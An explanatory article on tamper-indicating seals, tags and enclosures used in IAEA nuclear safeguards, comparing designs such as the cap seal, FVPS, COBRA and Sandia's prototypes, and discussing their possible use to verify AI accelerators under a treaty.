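# Tamper-indicating seals and enclosures from nuclear safeguards and their use on AI accelerators

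## What a seal does, and why inspectors use seals

Nuclear safeguards are technical measures for verifying that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful work to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out in 192 states, according to Madden's *Viewpoint* (2026). In much of this work, an inspector counts the containers in a store, measures some of their contents, and compares the results with the operator's accounts. The next visit may be months or even years later, and the operator has the building to itself in the meantime. The returning inspector cannot tell by looking at a closed drum whether its contents have changed.

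Inspectors can check an inventory by measuring everything again, but Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that has developed safeguards equipment since the late 1970s, describes such measurements as complicated and slow. An IAEA Bulletin article from the 1970s says the same about rebuilding an inventory from scratch. Using a seal is quicker and simpler. A seal, or tamper-indicating device, leaves evidence if someone gets into a container, though it does not stop them from getting in.

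### Seals, locks, alarms and tags

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for everything that comes later.

A lock resists or delays access, while a seal records it. Johnston (2005) drew this distinction in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, after his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had studied seal vulnerabilities for 13 years. An inspector who finds a seal cut through knows that someone may have been inside, so the seal has worked, even though a padlock cut the same way would have failed. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* states that the agency's seals give no physical protection and were not designed to. A "barrier seal" combines a lock and a seal in one device, but Johnston considers it a compromise that is neither the best lock nor the best seal. He also dislikes the term "tamper-proof", partly because a seal that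 nobody could tamper with could not leave evidence of tampering.

An intrusion alarm, such as a household burglar alarm, detects entry as it happens and alerts someone who can respond. It is useful only if help is nearby, so it doesn't suit an inspector who lives in another country. A conventional seal instead has to preserve evidence of entry until someone inspects it. Johnston treats this delay as the basic weakness of conventional seals, because it gives the intruder time to hide or erase the evidence, or to fit a counterfeit seal. Some electronic seals shorten the delay because inspectors can read them remotely, but the inspectors still can't prevent an opening.

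A tag identifies one particular object, as a number plate identifies a car. A number plate doesn't show whether someone has opened the bonnet, and a thief with a screwdriver can move it to a different car, so a good tag has to be hard to copy and hard to transfer. Johnston found that ordinary inventory tags, such as bar codes and radio-frequency chips, are rarely much use for detecting tampering because they are generally easy to remove and reapply, counterfeit or spoof. A seal has to be identifiable as well as show tampering. If every seal were identical, an intruder could cut one off and put on another, so the IAEA relies on markings unique to each seal.

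### Breaking a seal and defeating it

Anyone with pliers can break a typical wire seal in a second, but that does not defeat the seal, because the next inspector will find it damaged or missing. Johnston defines defeating a seal as removing it and then resealing the container, with either the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. The strength of the wire therefore matters much less than the difficulty of restoring the seal's appearance. The attacker is really trying to fool the person who examines the seal, and Johnston holds that this is true even of high-tech seals with automated readers.

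For that reason, he argues, a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its use protocol, which covers everything people do with the seal, officially or unofficially, from buying and shipping it to installing, inspecting, removing and disposing of it. The protocol also includes record-keeping, training and the rules for responding to signs of tampering.

Sealing involves many people, as the IAEA's traditional metal seal shows. Each copper and brass seal has unique markings inside, which the agency records before use. An inspector threads a wire around the item to be sealed, passes it through the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, an inspector on a later visit checks the wire and enclosure for interference, then cuts the wire and takes the whole assembly back to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the earlier images. A newer model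 allows this comparison on site. Every step has vulnerabilities unrelated to the metal itself. Someone could tamper with the seal in storage before its first use, or seal a door that nobody had properly closed, and Johnston mentions inspectors who falsely claim to have checked a seal.

A broken seal is evidence of access or damage, but it doesn't show what anyone did next. Either a thief or a careless forklift driver could have snapped the wire. The IAEA's safeguards glossary therefore lists evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment as a *possible* anomaly, alongside refusal of access and a significant difference in the inventory. The finding starts an inquiry, and inspectors may have to take the measurements that an intact seal would have let them skip.

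### Containment, surveillance and continuity of knowledge

Safeguards specialists file seals under "containment and surveillance". Containment means the physical barriers around an item, such as the walls of a store, the body of a cask or a bolted lid, together with the means of showing that they are intact. Surveillance means watching for movement, nowadays mostly by camera. Both are supplements. The basic measure, as Nuclear Engineering International explains, remains accountancy, with the independent measurements that support it. (The labels have not always been tidy: the 1970s Bulletin article called the seal the agency's simplest and oldest *surveillance* device.)

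Seals and enclosures depend on each other. A seal on a container's lid can reveal that someone opened the lid, but not that someone cut a hole in the back and welded it shut. The IAEA therefore treats a sealing system as having three parts: the container, the wire or other attachment, and the seal itself. Its inspectors have to examine all three before they can conclude that the system has worked. A thorough check covers the container's whole surface, including the welds. This is laborious, which is why there are tamper-indicating enclosures, whose entire surface shows or senses penetration.

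This equipment protects continuity of knowledge, the inspector's justified belief that an item is unchanged since someone last verified it. Suppose an inspector measures the material in a container on the first visit and then seals it. If the same seal is there on the second visit, it shows no sign of opening, and the container has no other way in, then the first measurement still holds and nobody has to repeat it. If any of those conditions fails, the measurement is evidence only of what the container held on the first visit.

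In Ukraine, where the war has impaired inspectors' physical access to facilities, the IAEA has relied on equipment already in place. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that containment and surveillance systems, unattended monitors and remote data collection have been vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge there. It also reports that the agency's electronic seals, digital cameras and other field systems had an availability above 99.9% over the year to June 2025.

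Iran is the harder case. The IAEA estimates that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the American and Israeli attacks of 2025, and Iran has not told the agency how much survived or where it is. When an interim peace accord in June 2026 raised the prospect of inspectors returning, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said their first task would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If the seals are intact, inspectors can still rely on what they knew about the material behind them. But inspectors have to visit a site to check its seals, and seals don't help at sites where inspectors never placed any. In November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into one enrichment plant or shown them its design (CNA, 2026,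 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

### What inspectors seal, and how much of it

Seals are also used outside safeguards. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023), a Sandia presentation on a new seal design, lists arms control, domestic security and commerce as other uses, and notes that commercial requirements are much less strict than those for verifying a treaty. In arms control, seals usually support chain of custody, so that each side can check that the object in front of it is the one it saw earlier and that nobody has opened it in between. Within a single country, a nuclear site can use seals to detect tampering by its own staff. For the designer, these uses differ in who might try to defeat the seal. A shipping company worries about petty thieves, whereas a treaty inspector has to allow for a government with laboratories,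 time and control of the building.

The IAEA seals nuclear material (in casks, drums and cabinets), equipment relevant to how a plant could be misused, and its own instruments. For plant equipment, the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* gives the example of a seal on a bolt, which assures inspectors that whatever the bolt holds in place, perhaps a door or a crane, has not moved in their absence. The agency's instruments include cameras in the host's building, which record operations that can last weeks, such as refuelling a reactor, while inspectors are away. If the host could open a camera unnoticed, inspectors could place little trust in its pictures. Wagman lists surveillance cameras among the things protected by passive seals, which need no power. The newer cameras also have tamper-indicating housings.

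Inspectors need the host state's agreement to use seals. The verification agreement summarised in *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) permits the IAEA to apply seals and install its own cameras only if the parties have agreed to this and specified it in the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed documents that accompany the main text.

The IAEA checks many seals for a small organisation. In 2025 it verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras during nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of seals verified has fallen, from about 27,900 in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023. These figures count seals checked during the year, which may differ from the number in place. The IAEA worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations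 in 2024, the most recent year with a figure, so the average is roughly 20 verified seals per site, though a large spent-fuel store will have far more than a small laboratory. About 275 inspectors regularly went into the field as of 2022. Based on the 2021 total, that is roughly a hundred seals per inspector per year, in addition to measuring, sampling and camera work.

### The hardware in an AI data centre

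The hardware in an AI data centre is nested. The innermost part is the accelerator, a chip specialised for the computation AI models require. The manufacturer mounts it on a circuit board, close to fast memory and the components that regulate its power. One or more boards go into a server, a metal chassis that also contains ordinary processors and network cards. Many server designs hold four or eight accelerators. Servers slide into a rack, a steel frame roughly the height of a tall person. Many racks wired together make a cluster, and the largest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

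A seal designer has to consider what enters these boxes as much as the boxes themselves. A storage drum can stay shut for a decade, but technicians need to get into a rack to replace failed parts. A densely packed rack may draw more than 100 kilowatts through thick power conductors. Practically all of that power turns into heat, so in newer designs hoses carry liquid coolant to plates on the chips and back out. Optical cables, which are glass fibres that carry data as light, connect the racks to one another, while copper cables usually cover the shorter distances inside a rack.

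An agreement on AI could depend on accelerators staying as inspectors last saw them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers rules on training large models, such as a requirement to stop training once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level, and examines how mechanisms built onto the chips could verify compliance. Inspectors would presumably have to check in person that these mechanisms were present and intact. An owner who could open a server unobserved between visits might disable a mechanism or feed it false readings, then restore everything before the inspectors returned. Seals are an obvious candidate for detecting such access, although nobody has yet published a trial of a safeguards seal on an AI server.

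## Loop seals and fibre-optic seals

Most seals on nuclear containers are loop seals. An inspector passes a wire or an optical fibre through the closure, for example the hasp of a cabinet door, and locks both ends into a small seal body. To open the door, someone has to cut the loop, pull an end out of the body or break into the body. A well-designed seal is permanently marked in each case, and its unique identity helps inspectors detect if someone has replaced it.

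Passive loop seals need no power, and opening one causes a physical change that an inspector finds later. Active loop seals have a battery and electronics that test the loop at intervals and record the time of any break. The difference could matter in an AI data centre, where technicians need regular access to the racks.

### The metal cap seal

The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal, known as the cap seal, since the 1960s. Smartt and colleagues, who described a possible successor in 2024, report that its unique markings are an identification number and random scratches that staff add by hand. After an inspector snaps the two halves together over the wire, the seal needs no attention and may stay in place for years.

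An intruder who cuts the wire leaves a gap or a splice that the inspector can look for on the next visit. Forcing the cap should bend or mark the metal. A substitute seal will have the wrong scratches, but these are hidden inside the closed seal until staff in Vienna examine it. Staff there also monitor returned seals for radiation, according to the IAEA's 2025 report on safeguards.

The inspector therefore leaves the site without knowing whether the seal was the original. If staff in Vienna then find the wrong markings, someone has to return to the site. If the seals waiting in Iran are of this type, inspectors could look for damage during the visit but would need staff in Vienna to confirm that nobody had swapped them. Every full check also uses up a seal, so an item that is to stay sealed needs a new one.

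Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn (2014), in *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities*, accept that the cap seal is robust, small and inexpensive, but object that it creates work and that inspectors cannot verify its integrity in place. The 2024 paper by Smartt and colleagues adds a security argument. An adversary has more time to plan an attack on a seal the longer it stays on a container, and more time to exploit a weakness they have found the longer the design stays in service. By that reasoning, the cap seal, a design from the 1960s, is overdue for retirement, but the reasoning also applies to its replacements. Inspectors remove a cap seal at every full check, whereas a seal they can verify in place might stay on for a decade unless they change it on a schedule.

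### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

In 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements for a new passive loop seal. *Safeguarding the Future*, its public call for better designs, described the basic problem as closing a container, room or cask and coming back three years later. Inspectors had to be able to install the seal with few tools and verify it on site. Its body had to reveal tampering, and the wire had to stay in the body under a constant load of up to 30 kg. The agency also wanted the seal to survive a fall of 1.2 metres, a person stepping on it, and up to three years at temperatures between −50 and +150 °C.

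The difficulty of developing a new seal was only partly technical. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, by Enders, Baird and colleagues at the IAEA (2021), describes the cap seal as ingrained in the culture of safeguards. The team had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and the new seal also had to be acceptable where the agency shares equipment with other authorities.

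The result was the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), which the agency presented in 2022. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough transparent plastic, and contains no battery or electronics. Like the cap seal, it has unique patterns etched into its surfaces. The new part of the system is the reader, which combines custom software with a special lens and light in a purpose-built case. According to Wagman, the inspector attaches the seal without tools, enters its location in the software and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters with the facility information. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the two sets. A changed pattern or a damaged body would be evidence of substitution or opening. The reader also logs who attached and checked each seal, where and when. According to the IAEA, staff previously had to track this by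 hand.

Inspectors now get the result while they are still on site and can ask the operator about it, but they have to trust a reader that travels with them into the host's country. Someone who could alter the reader or its stored pictures might get a false seal accepted. Headquarters keeps a copy of the reference photographs, which limits this risk if somebody compares the new pictures with that copy when there is doubt.

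The changeover has been slow. The IAEA was piloting the FVPS in 2022, planned to expand its use from 2023 and intended eventually to replace every cap seal. In August 2025 it reported that the new seal was still "gradually" replacing the old one, but gave neither a count nor a completion date. Inspectors in 2026 are presumably using both. The job is large, since the agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to Wagman.

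### Fibre loops that inspectors photograph

A skilled person can splice a cut metal wire, and the join may be hard to find. It is much harder to rejoin a cut bundle of thin optical fibres so that each one still carries light to its original position. The COBRA seal relies on this difficulty. *Sandia Safeguards Overview* (Blair, 2012) reports that Sandia developed the seal in the 1980s and that Aquila Technologies Group became its commercial supplier.

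COBRA's loop is a cable of many plastic fibres. When the inspector closes the seal body over the two ends, a blade inside cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone into the cable then comes out only through the uncut fibres, forming a pattern of bright and dark dots that the inspector photographs. On the next visit, the inspector lights the cable again and compares the new image with the old one.

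A matching image is evidence that the seal is the original and that its loop is intact. In a replacement seal, the blade would have cut a different set of fibres. If someone had cut the cable and rejoined it, some fibres would probably be dark or in the wrong place. The seal itself needs no power, and the inspector can leave it in place after a successful check. The inspector removes it by cutting the cable, after which it cannot be reused.

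An IAEA overview of safeguards gives a figure of about 2,000 COBRA seals a year. Inspectors typically install each COBRA seal with a metal cap seal, so an intruder has to defeat two devices that work on different principles.

### Fibre loops that keep a log

A photograph shows that someone broke a loop, but not when or how many times. Active fibre-optic seals provide this information by repeatedly sending light round the loop.

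The IAEA has long used a fibre-optic seal called the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS). Its electronic unit sends a pulse of light through the fibre at short intervals, and the pulses stop arriving when someone cuts or unplugs the fibre. The unit records the date, time and duration of the opening in encrypted memory. Inspectors can read the log remotely, and the agency links these seals to its cameras.

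The log also lets operators open a sealed item legitimately while inspectors are away. With a cap seal, the operator has to wait for an inspector or break the seal and explain why. With an active seal, according to the IAEA overview, the agency can allow national authorities and operators to attach and detach the loop themselves. If an operator reports opening a cabinet on Tuesday from 10:00 to 10:30, the log should show that opening, and the operator would have to explain any others. The log doesn't show what anyone took out or put in during that half-hour, so inspectors need camera footage or a new measurement to check.

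In an active seal, a dead battery or failed electronics could leave a gap in the log that looks like tampering. The electronics also add targets besides the fibre. An intruder might try to alter the log or imitate the returning pulses, so the unit needs a tamper-indicating case and its messages need protection.

### Sandia's radio seals

Sandia worked on protecting messages before it made electronic seals. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it developed unattended seismic stations. Such a station may stand on another party's land, so whoever receives its readings has to know that nobody changed them on the way. Blair traces the laboratory's expertise in data authentication to this work.

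To authenticate messages, the seal and the inspector's receiver usually share a secret number, called a key. The seal's processor combines the key with each message to compute a short code, and sends the code with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the codes. If the host has changed even one character, the codes will not match, and without the key the host can't compute a correct one. Inspectors can therefore use a radio link even if the host can overhear, record or block it. If the host blocks messages, the unexpected silence gives inspectors a reason to visit.

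Sandia built this into the Authenticated Item Monitoring System (AIMS) in 1989. AIMS consisted of a radio seal and a receiver system in a tamper-indicating enclosure. According to *Sandia National Laboratories' Contributions to the International Safeguards Regime* (Blair, 2015), its early use was in domestic safeguards at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State.

The next seal, the T-1, was an active fibre-optic loop seal with two-way radio, so the receiver could send commands as well as collect reports. It monitored both the loop and its own case. The IAEA accepted it for one facility, the K-Area plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In the T-1A, Sandia fitted a smaller battery, moved the antenna inside, and switched to a plastic case and plastic fibre.

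The Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) was developed from the same line of seals. Sandia gave it a longer radio range and cryptography approved by the American standards institute NIST, and based its security, power and communications on a common design framework. As with the earlier seals, staff can open and close the loop repeatedly, and the seal records each event with a time stamp in an authenticated log. In 2014 Smartt and colleagues listed the RMSA with the cap seal, COBRA and EOSS as common containment equipment.

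The IAEA has since started to replace EOSS with a different electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), and reported that it had deployed AUAS in eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. The seal's designers finished designing a wireless version in 2024. The word "asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, in which the seal signs each message with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. That would suit equipment that the IAEA shares with a national authority, because both could check the seal's messages without holding a shared secret key that would let either of them forge messages.

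### The Ceramic Seal

Active fibre seals are bulkier and more complicated than cap seals. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory tried to fit some of an active fibre seal's protection into the Ceramic Seal, a cylinder 25 mm high and 24 mm across. They intended it as a modern alternative to the cap seal and other single-use seals.

The body is made of 99.8% pure alumina, a hard ceramic. The designers chose it because it is frangible, meaning it tends to break into fragments when someone tries to deform it. A metal cap may bend and then bend back, but an intruder who cracks a ceramic body has to reassemble the pieces so well that nobody notices the joins. The designers also judged alumina strong enough to survive ordinary knocks.

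To install the seal, the inspector loops the wire around the item and pushes its ends into winding grooves in the base, which grip them without a knot or a crimp. The battery goes in next. The inspector then snaps on the cap, and a ring holds it. Closing the seal connects cap and base and so powers up the electronics. Through contacts on the outside, the inspector then loads the seal's identity, the time, its secret keys and an interval for routine reports. The seal accepts this programming only once, so an intruder can't reload it later with keys of their own. (SecuritySeal, another Sandia project, derives its key from random variation in its own parts.)

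While the seal is in use, its electronics monitor the connection between cap and base, which breaks if somebody opens the seal, and a set of "tamper planes", which are conducting tracks embedded in the ceramic. *Ceramic Seal* (Smartt, Romero and colleagues, 2016) shows such a track in a spiral, so that a drill going through the wall is likely to cut it. When a signal can no longer pass, the software records a tamper attempt. Each record carries an authentication code that depends on the secret key, the seal's identity number, a clock and a message count that never repeats. The count prevents the host from recording a message that reports no tampering and replaying it later as a new one.

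A fluorescent coating, transparent in normal light, protects the outside of the seal. Damage to the coating shows up under an ultraviolet lamp, and the developers photographed it with an iPhone or iPod in a printed frame. A laser can also read the fine texture of the ceramic through the coating, which gives a second way to identify the seal.

Inspectors check the seal on site. In the Savannah River design, the inspector slides the seal into a module attached to a rugged handheld computer. If the stored records are in order, the module indicates that the check is complete. Otherwise it directs the inspector to the computer for details. Sandia built a tablet interface that collects the same records and sends them over Wi-Fi to a central data system. The designers expected the seal to last 12 years under stressed conditions.

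The prototype's one large gap was that its electronics monitored the body but not the wire loop, so someone could cut and splice the wire without leaving a record in the log. Smartt and colleagues acknowledged this and left wire monitoring to later research. They mentioned external instruments that an inspector could connect to the wire at installation and again at verification. In this respect the Ceramic Seal was less advanced than the fibre seals Sandia had been making since the 1980s.

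A specialist team reviewed the design for vulnerabilities while it was still changing, and the designers went through several versions of the wire path before choosing one. By 2016 the two laboratories were fabricating and testing seals, but the IAEA later adopted the much simpler FVPS to replace the cap seal.

### The Puck seals

Sandia's next project dropped the electronics and aimed for evidence of tampering that an inspector could see at a glance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Sandia's scientists continued this work and stressed that the IAEA was not a customer. They used the agency's 2020 requirements as a guide but did not try to meet them all.

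The Puck is a transparent disc, 30 mm across and 15 mm high, full of brightly coloured specks. It turns black when air gets in because it contains L-DOPA, a colourless chemical that reacts with oxygen in an alkaline solution to form a dark substance resembling melanin, the pigment in skin. The team used the solution to soak coloured water beads, which are made of the same absorbent polymer as nappy filling, then chopped them up in an ordinary blender and mixed the pieces with silicone. Oxygen passes easily through silicone, so even a small hole eventually and irreversibly blackens the whole interior.

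The specks also identify each seal, because they settle differently in every Puck and the silicone fixes them in place when it cures. In *Puck Loop Seal (Final Project Technical Report)*, Smartt, Corbin and colleagues treat the bubbles that form during processing as another identifying feature.

The shell is a 3D-printed plastic similar to acrylic, and it has to keep oxygen out for the whole life of the seal, even though the inspector has to push a wire through it. The wire pierces four soft, rubber-like plugs, two in the lid and two in the base, which should close tightly around it. Inside, small teeth hold the wire as in a cable tie, so it slides only one way. The wire also passes through two hollow cones with slots in their sides. If someone pulls hard enough, a cone collapses and lets in air, which darkens the seal.

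An early version held the wire with glue instead. The inspector would have pushed the wire through a pouch of adhesive and hardened the glue with an ultraviolet penlight, which took about two minutes. The team dropped the adhesive because it did not expect it to withstand the IAEA's 30 kg load (Smartt et al., 2023).

#### What the tests found

The team assembled Pucks in an air-free glovebox, then took them out and watched for darkening without tampering. Of 83 Pucks made for the main tests, one darkened after leaving the glovebox and another four darkened after the team inserted the wire. Pulling the wire out turned the seals black, as intended. Smartt and colleagues then report a series of environmental tests in the 2024 paper.

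Pucks showed no damage after falls of one, two and three metres, or under forces of up to 350 pounds (about 160 kg) from the top and the side.

Heat caused more trouble. The team kept Pucks at five temperatures between −30 and +70 °C for up to four days, removed a pair from each temperature every 24 hours and drilled a 1.6 mm hole in one. The undrilled Pucks looked unchanged at 40 °C or below but darkened visibly at 55 and 70 °C. Pucks kept at those two higher temperatures still went fully black within an hour or two of drilling. The tested range was much narrower than the IAEA had asked for, and four days is a small fraction of three years. A rack's exhaust air can be hot enough for the darkening to matter there too. Up to 500 hours of on-and-off ultraviolet light had a similar effect to heat.

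For the radiation test, eight Pucks without wires spent 12 days in a chamber with a plutonium-beryllium neutron source. The Pucks about 15 to 20 cm from the source received a dose rate several thousand times the natural background. They still looked the same as an unexposed Puck, and turned black within half an hour of being drilled. The Pucks touching the source turned almost completely black before they were drilled. Drilling them made no visible difference, so they could no longer reveal an opening.

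The most serious problem was that Pucks darkened within two to four months at room temperature, even without heat or radiation. To find out why, the team made 85 more, five each of 17 variants. They varied the number of plugs and the type of silicone, arranged the beads in layers, and sealed some plugs with clear nail polish. Every variant with plugs aged significantly, and after three or four months some Pucks were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for opened seals. Only Pucks without plugs still looked fresh after four months, but they leave no way to thread a wire. In their slides for the same meeting, which list 14 variants rather than 17, Smartt and colleagues count five false alarms after three days and about 20 after 128 days.

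The team attributes this to the printed rubber, which dries out, becomes brittle and porous, and lets in traces of air. It planned to try other rubbers, so the fault may lie in the material rather than the principle of the seal. The team also suggested in its slides that the pattern of ageing could help to identify a seal, since it would be hard to counterfeit. As tested, though, the Puck was unsuitable for a store where inspectors return after a year or more. After a false alarm, they would have to repeat the measurement. Worse, if old Pucks often go black by themselves, a host who has opened one can blame the colour change on age.

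Sandia builds the seals in an oxygen-free glovebox, so an intruder could presumably work on an installed seal inside an oxygen-free enclosure without triggering the colour change. Drilling a hole in ordinary air doesn't test for this attack. The intruder would still have to repair the shell and the cones invisibly.

#### Adding a chip to the Puck

Oak Ridge National Laboratory joined Sandia to develop a second version, the Puck/SAW, which has a larger body of the same design with a surface acoustic wave (SAW) chip and an antenna inside. The chip turns a radio pulse from the reader into a ripple that travels across its surface, and the reflections go back out as a radio signal that can identify the seal. The pulse powers the chip, so the seal needs no battery. The chip also lets the inspector check from a distance that the wire is unbroken, which the Ceramic Seal's electronics could not do.

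Smartt explains in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* that the laboratories designed the seal for dry stores of spent fuel, which hold so many sealed containers that checking them is a heavy burden. An inspector who walks up to each container also receives a radiation dose. Reading the seals from further away would reduce the time and the dose. Unlike EOSS or the RMSA, the chip works only when someone reads it, so an inspector learns the state of the wire at that moment but gets no history of openings.

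Savannah River National Laboratory has developed another passive alternative, the Hydra Seal, in which glue cured by ultraviolet light holds the wire inside a clear acrylic cube. The laboratory lists arms control and safeguards among the seal's possible uses.

### The designs compared

None of these seals has a published unit price. Smartt and colleagues describe the cap seal as inexpensive, but its purchase price is probably a small part of the total cost, because each seal has to be taken to Vienna for staff to examine.

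| Seal | Evidence of opening | Where inspectors verify it | Power in the seal | Reusable | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Cut or spliced wire, damaged cap, wrong scratches | Wire on site, markings in Vienna | None | No | "Inexpensive", no price |
| FVPS | Difference from the reference photographs | On site, with a reader | None | Probably not | No published price |
| COBRA | Changed pattern of light from the cut fibres | On site, by photograph | None | No | No published price |
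| EOSS | Interrupted light pulses, with date, time and duration | On site or remotely | Yes | Yes | No published price |
| T-1, T-1A and RMSA | Authenticated log of loop openings, monitored case | On site or by radio | Battery | Yes | No published price |
| Ceramic Seal (prototype) | Broken ceramic, damaged coating, log of breaks in the body | On site, with a reader | Battery | No | No published price |
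| Puck (prototype) | Specks turn black when air enters | On site, by eye | None | No | No published price |
| Puck/SAW (prototype) | As for the Puck, plus a broken wire detected by radio | On site, from a distance | None, the reader supplies it | No | No published price |

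## How a seal or a server is told from a copy

Seals carry unique markings so that a host can't open a container and then fit an identical spare. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, counts the substitution of identical parts among the easiest ways to defeat seals, secure containers and inspectors' own instruments. A server also needs a unique identity, because the host can replace it with a replica if inspectors recognise it only by its appearance and a printed number.

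### Copying an identifier and moving it

Tolk, an engineer at Sandia, describes a tag as a pattern plus a means of attaching the pattern to an object. An attacker can attack the pattern by copying it onto a second object, or attack the attachment by moving the original from one object to another.

Making a mark resistant to one of these attacks does not make it resistant to the other. Moving a serial number engraved deep in a server's steel chassis would mean cutting out the metal, but anyone with an engraving tool can put the same number on another chassis. Forgers may be unable to reproduce a hologram on a peel-off sticker, but a careful person can lift the sticker off with a blade.

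Copying a tag gives two objects the same identity, and inspectors may notice if both turn up in their records. Moving a tag creates no duplicate, so the inspectors' best chance of detecting it is to find damage to the tag or to the surface under it.

Don Bauder, who started Sandia's work on tags, set out four rules about copying, which Tolk repeats. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a design, as counterfeiters in Hong Kong had just done with the holograms on credit cards. A copyist can also reproduce any surface feature, at least down to the finest detail an inspector could check in the field, and any flat pattern, however complicated. A pattern made by a random process in more than two dimensions is the hardest to copy. By these rules, a skilled forger could copy the scratches in the IAEA's cap seal, which are protected mainly because nobody can see them until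 the seal is open. The randomly scattered specks in Sandia's Puck are closer to the kind of pattern that is hardest to copy.

According to Tolk, how good a tag has to be depends on how much an attacker might spend on each forgery and how long they will have the tagged object to themselves. For some systems, he estimates that an attacker might spend as much as several million dollars per tag. A server with eight accelerators sells for several hundred thousand dollars, so a smuggler would spend far less than that on a forgery, but a government evading a treaty might spend that much.

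### Reflective particle tags

Sandia designed the reflective particle tag for counting nuclear missiles. Mobile missiles are hard to gather in one place for a count. Under a treaty that allowed each side a fixed number, inspectors could tag every permitted missile, and any missile they later found without a valid tag would be illegal. A host that wanted to cheat could try to copy a tag to make an extra missile look legal, or move a tag from an old missile to a new one. American officials demonstrated the system to the Soviet delegation in 1989 during the talks on START, the treaty limiting both sides' long-range nuclear weapons.

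The tag consists of crushed micaceous hematite, a shiny and flaky iron ore, in a clear adhesive. Someone paints the mixture directly onto the object, and the particles set at random positions and angles. Under a small lamp, only the facets at the right angle reflect light into the camera, so the tag appears as scattered bright dots. Different facets light up when the lamp moves, whereas a printed photograph of the tag would keep showing the same dots. A forger therefore has to reproduce the tilt of thousands of particles as well as their positions.

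The adhesive makes the pattern hard to move to another object. Tolk requires it to grip the surface so well that it breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it off. Because the adhesive also holds the particles in place, breaking it destroys the pattern. He considers this almost as secure as using a random pattern in the object's own material, which would be ideal but is often impractical, especially when the other side makes the object.

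To read a tag, the inspector aligns a camera with reference marks to within about a millimetre, photographs the tag under at least two lighting angles and compares the pictures with earlier ones. Sandia first tried instant-print cameras. The prints looked like photographs of a starry sky, and experienced operators could match the patterns very reliably but couldn't always tell whether a pattern had shifted slightly, as it might in a careful forgery. With video cameras, a computer could align the two images, subtract one from the other and measure the light that remained. Tolk also wanted inspectors to examine the tag through a small microscope to confirm that the dots came from real particles of the right material.

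#### How well software matches the tags

*Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes a Sandia team's test of newer software on 4,932 photographs of 244 tags, taken under four lighting directions. The team compared one photograph of each tag with the whole collection, about 1.2 million comparisons in all. The software looked for distinctive patches in both images and calculated the share that lined up. That share averaged 45% when the tag and the lighting were the same, and 0.02% for all other pairs.

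The extremes were closer together, because a few blurred photographs brought the lowest true match down to 3.28% and the highest false match reached 0.46%. The team therefore added a second test, which rejected any pair of images that the software could align only by shifting, rotating or resizing one of them more than a slightly misplaced camera would explain. All 1,005 true matches passed and no false ones did. Photographs of the same tag under different lamps matched no better than photographs of different tags, which supports the claim that a flat copy would fail.

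These results show that the software distinguishes genuine tags from one another, but nobody in the experiment tried to forge a tag. A forgery that reproduced even a tenth of the patches under each lamp would score well above the highest false match and might pass. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that their software could not yet detect small altered areas, and planned to add image subtraction to find them. Tolk's statement that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a well-designed tag dates from 1992 and comes from the tag's developer.

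Lining up a reader against each tag takes time, so Smartt, McDaniel and colleagues worked on a handheld reader that does not touch the tag. A later patent from National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags*, covers a version that takes a rapid burst of pictures once its position and angle are close enough. Such a reader would help in a data centre with thousands of servers.

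Sandia has also tried scribing patterns into metal, which avoids glue. Blair describes marks between 10 and 120 nanometres deep in titanium and stainless steel, with a large pattern for quick identification and microscopic features for verification. Such a mark is very hard to move. Blair calls the microscopic features non-reproducible, which is hard to reconcile with Bauder's rule that any surface feature can be duplicated, unless inspectors can check finer detail than Bauder thought practical.

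#### When a tag is also a seal

A particle tag in the middle of a server's lid identifies the lid but doesn't show whether the server has been opened. If an inspector paints the same mixture across the gap between lid and chassis, opening the server should crack it, so the tag also works as a seal. For this reason, Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010) call the particle tag a "tag and seal". Gonzales and colleagues describe placing it over other seals.

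### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function (PUF) also relies on random variation, but a circuit rather than a camera measures it. In one common type, the variation is in a chip's memory cells. Each cell has two halves that are designed to be identical but always differ slightly. When the power comes on, most cells settle into a 0 or a 1 depending on which half is stronger. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip but is roughly the same each time a given chip is powered on.

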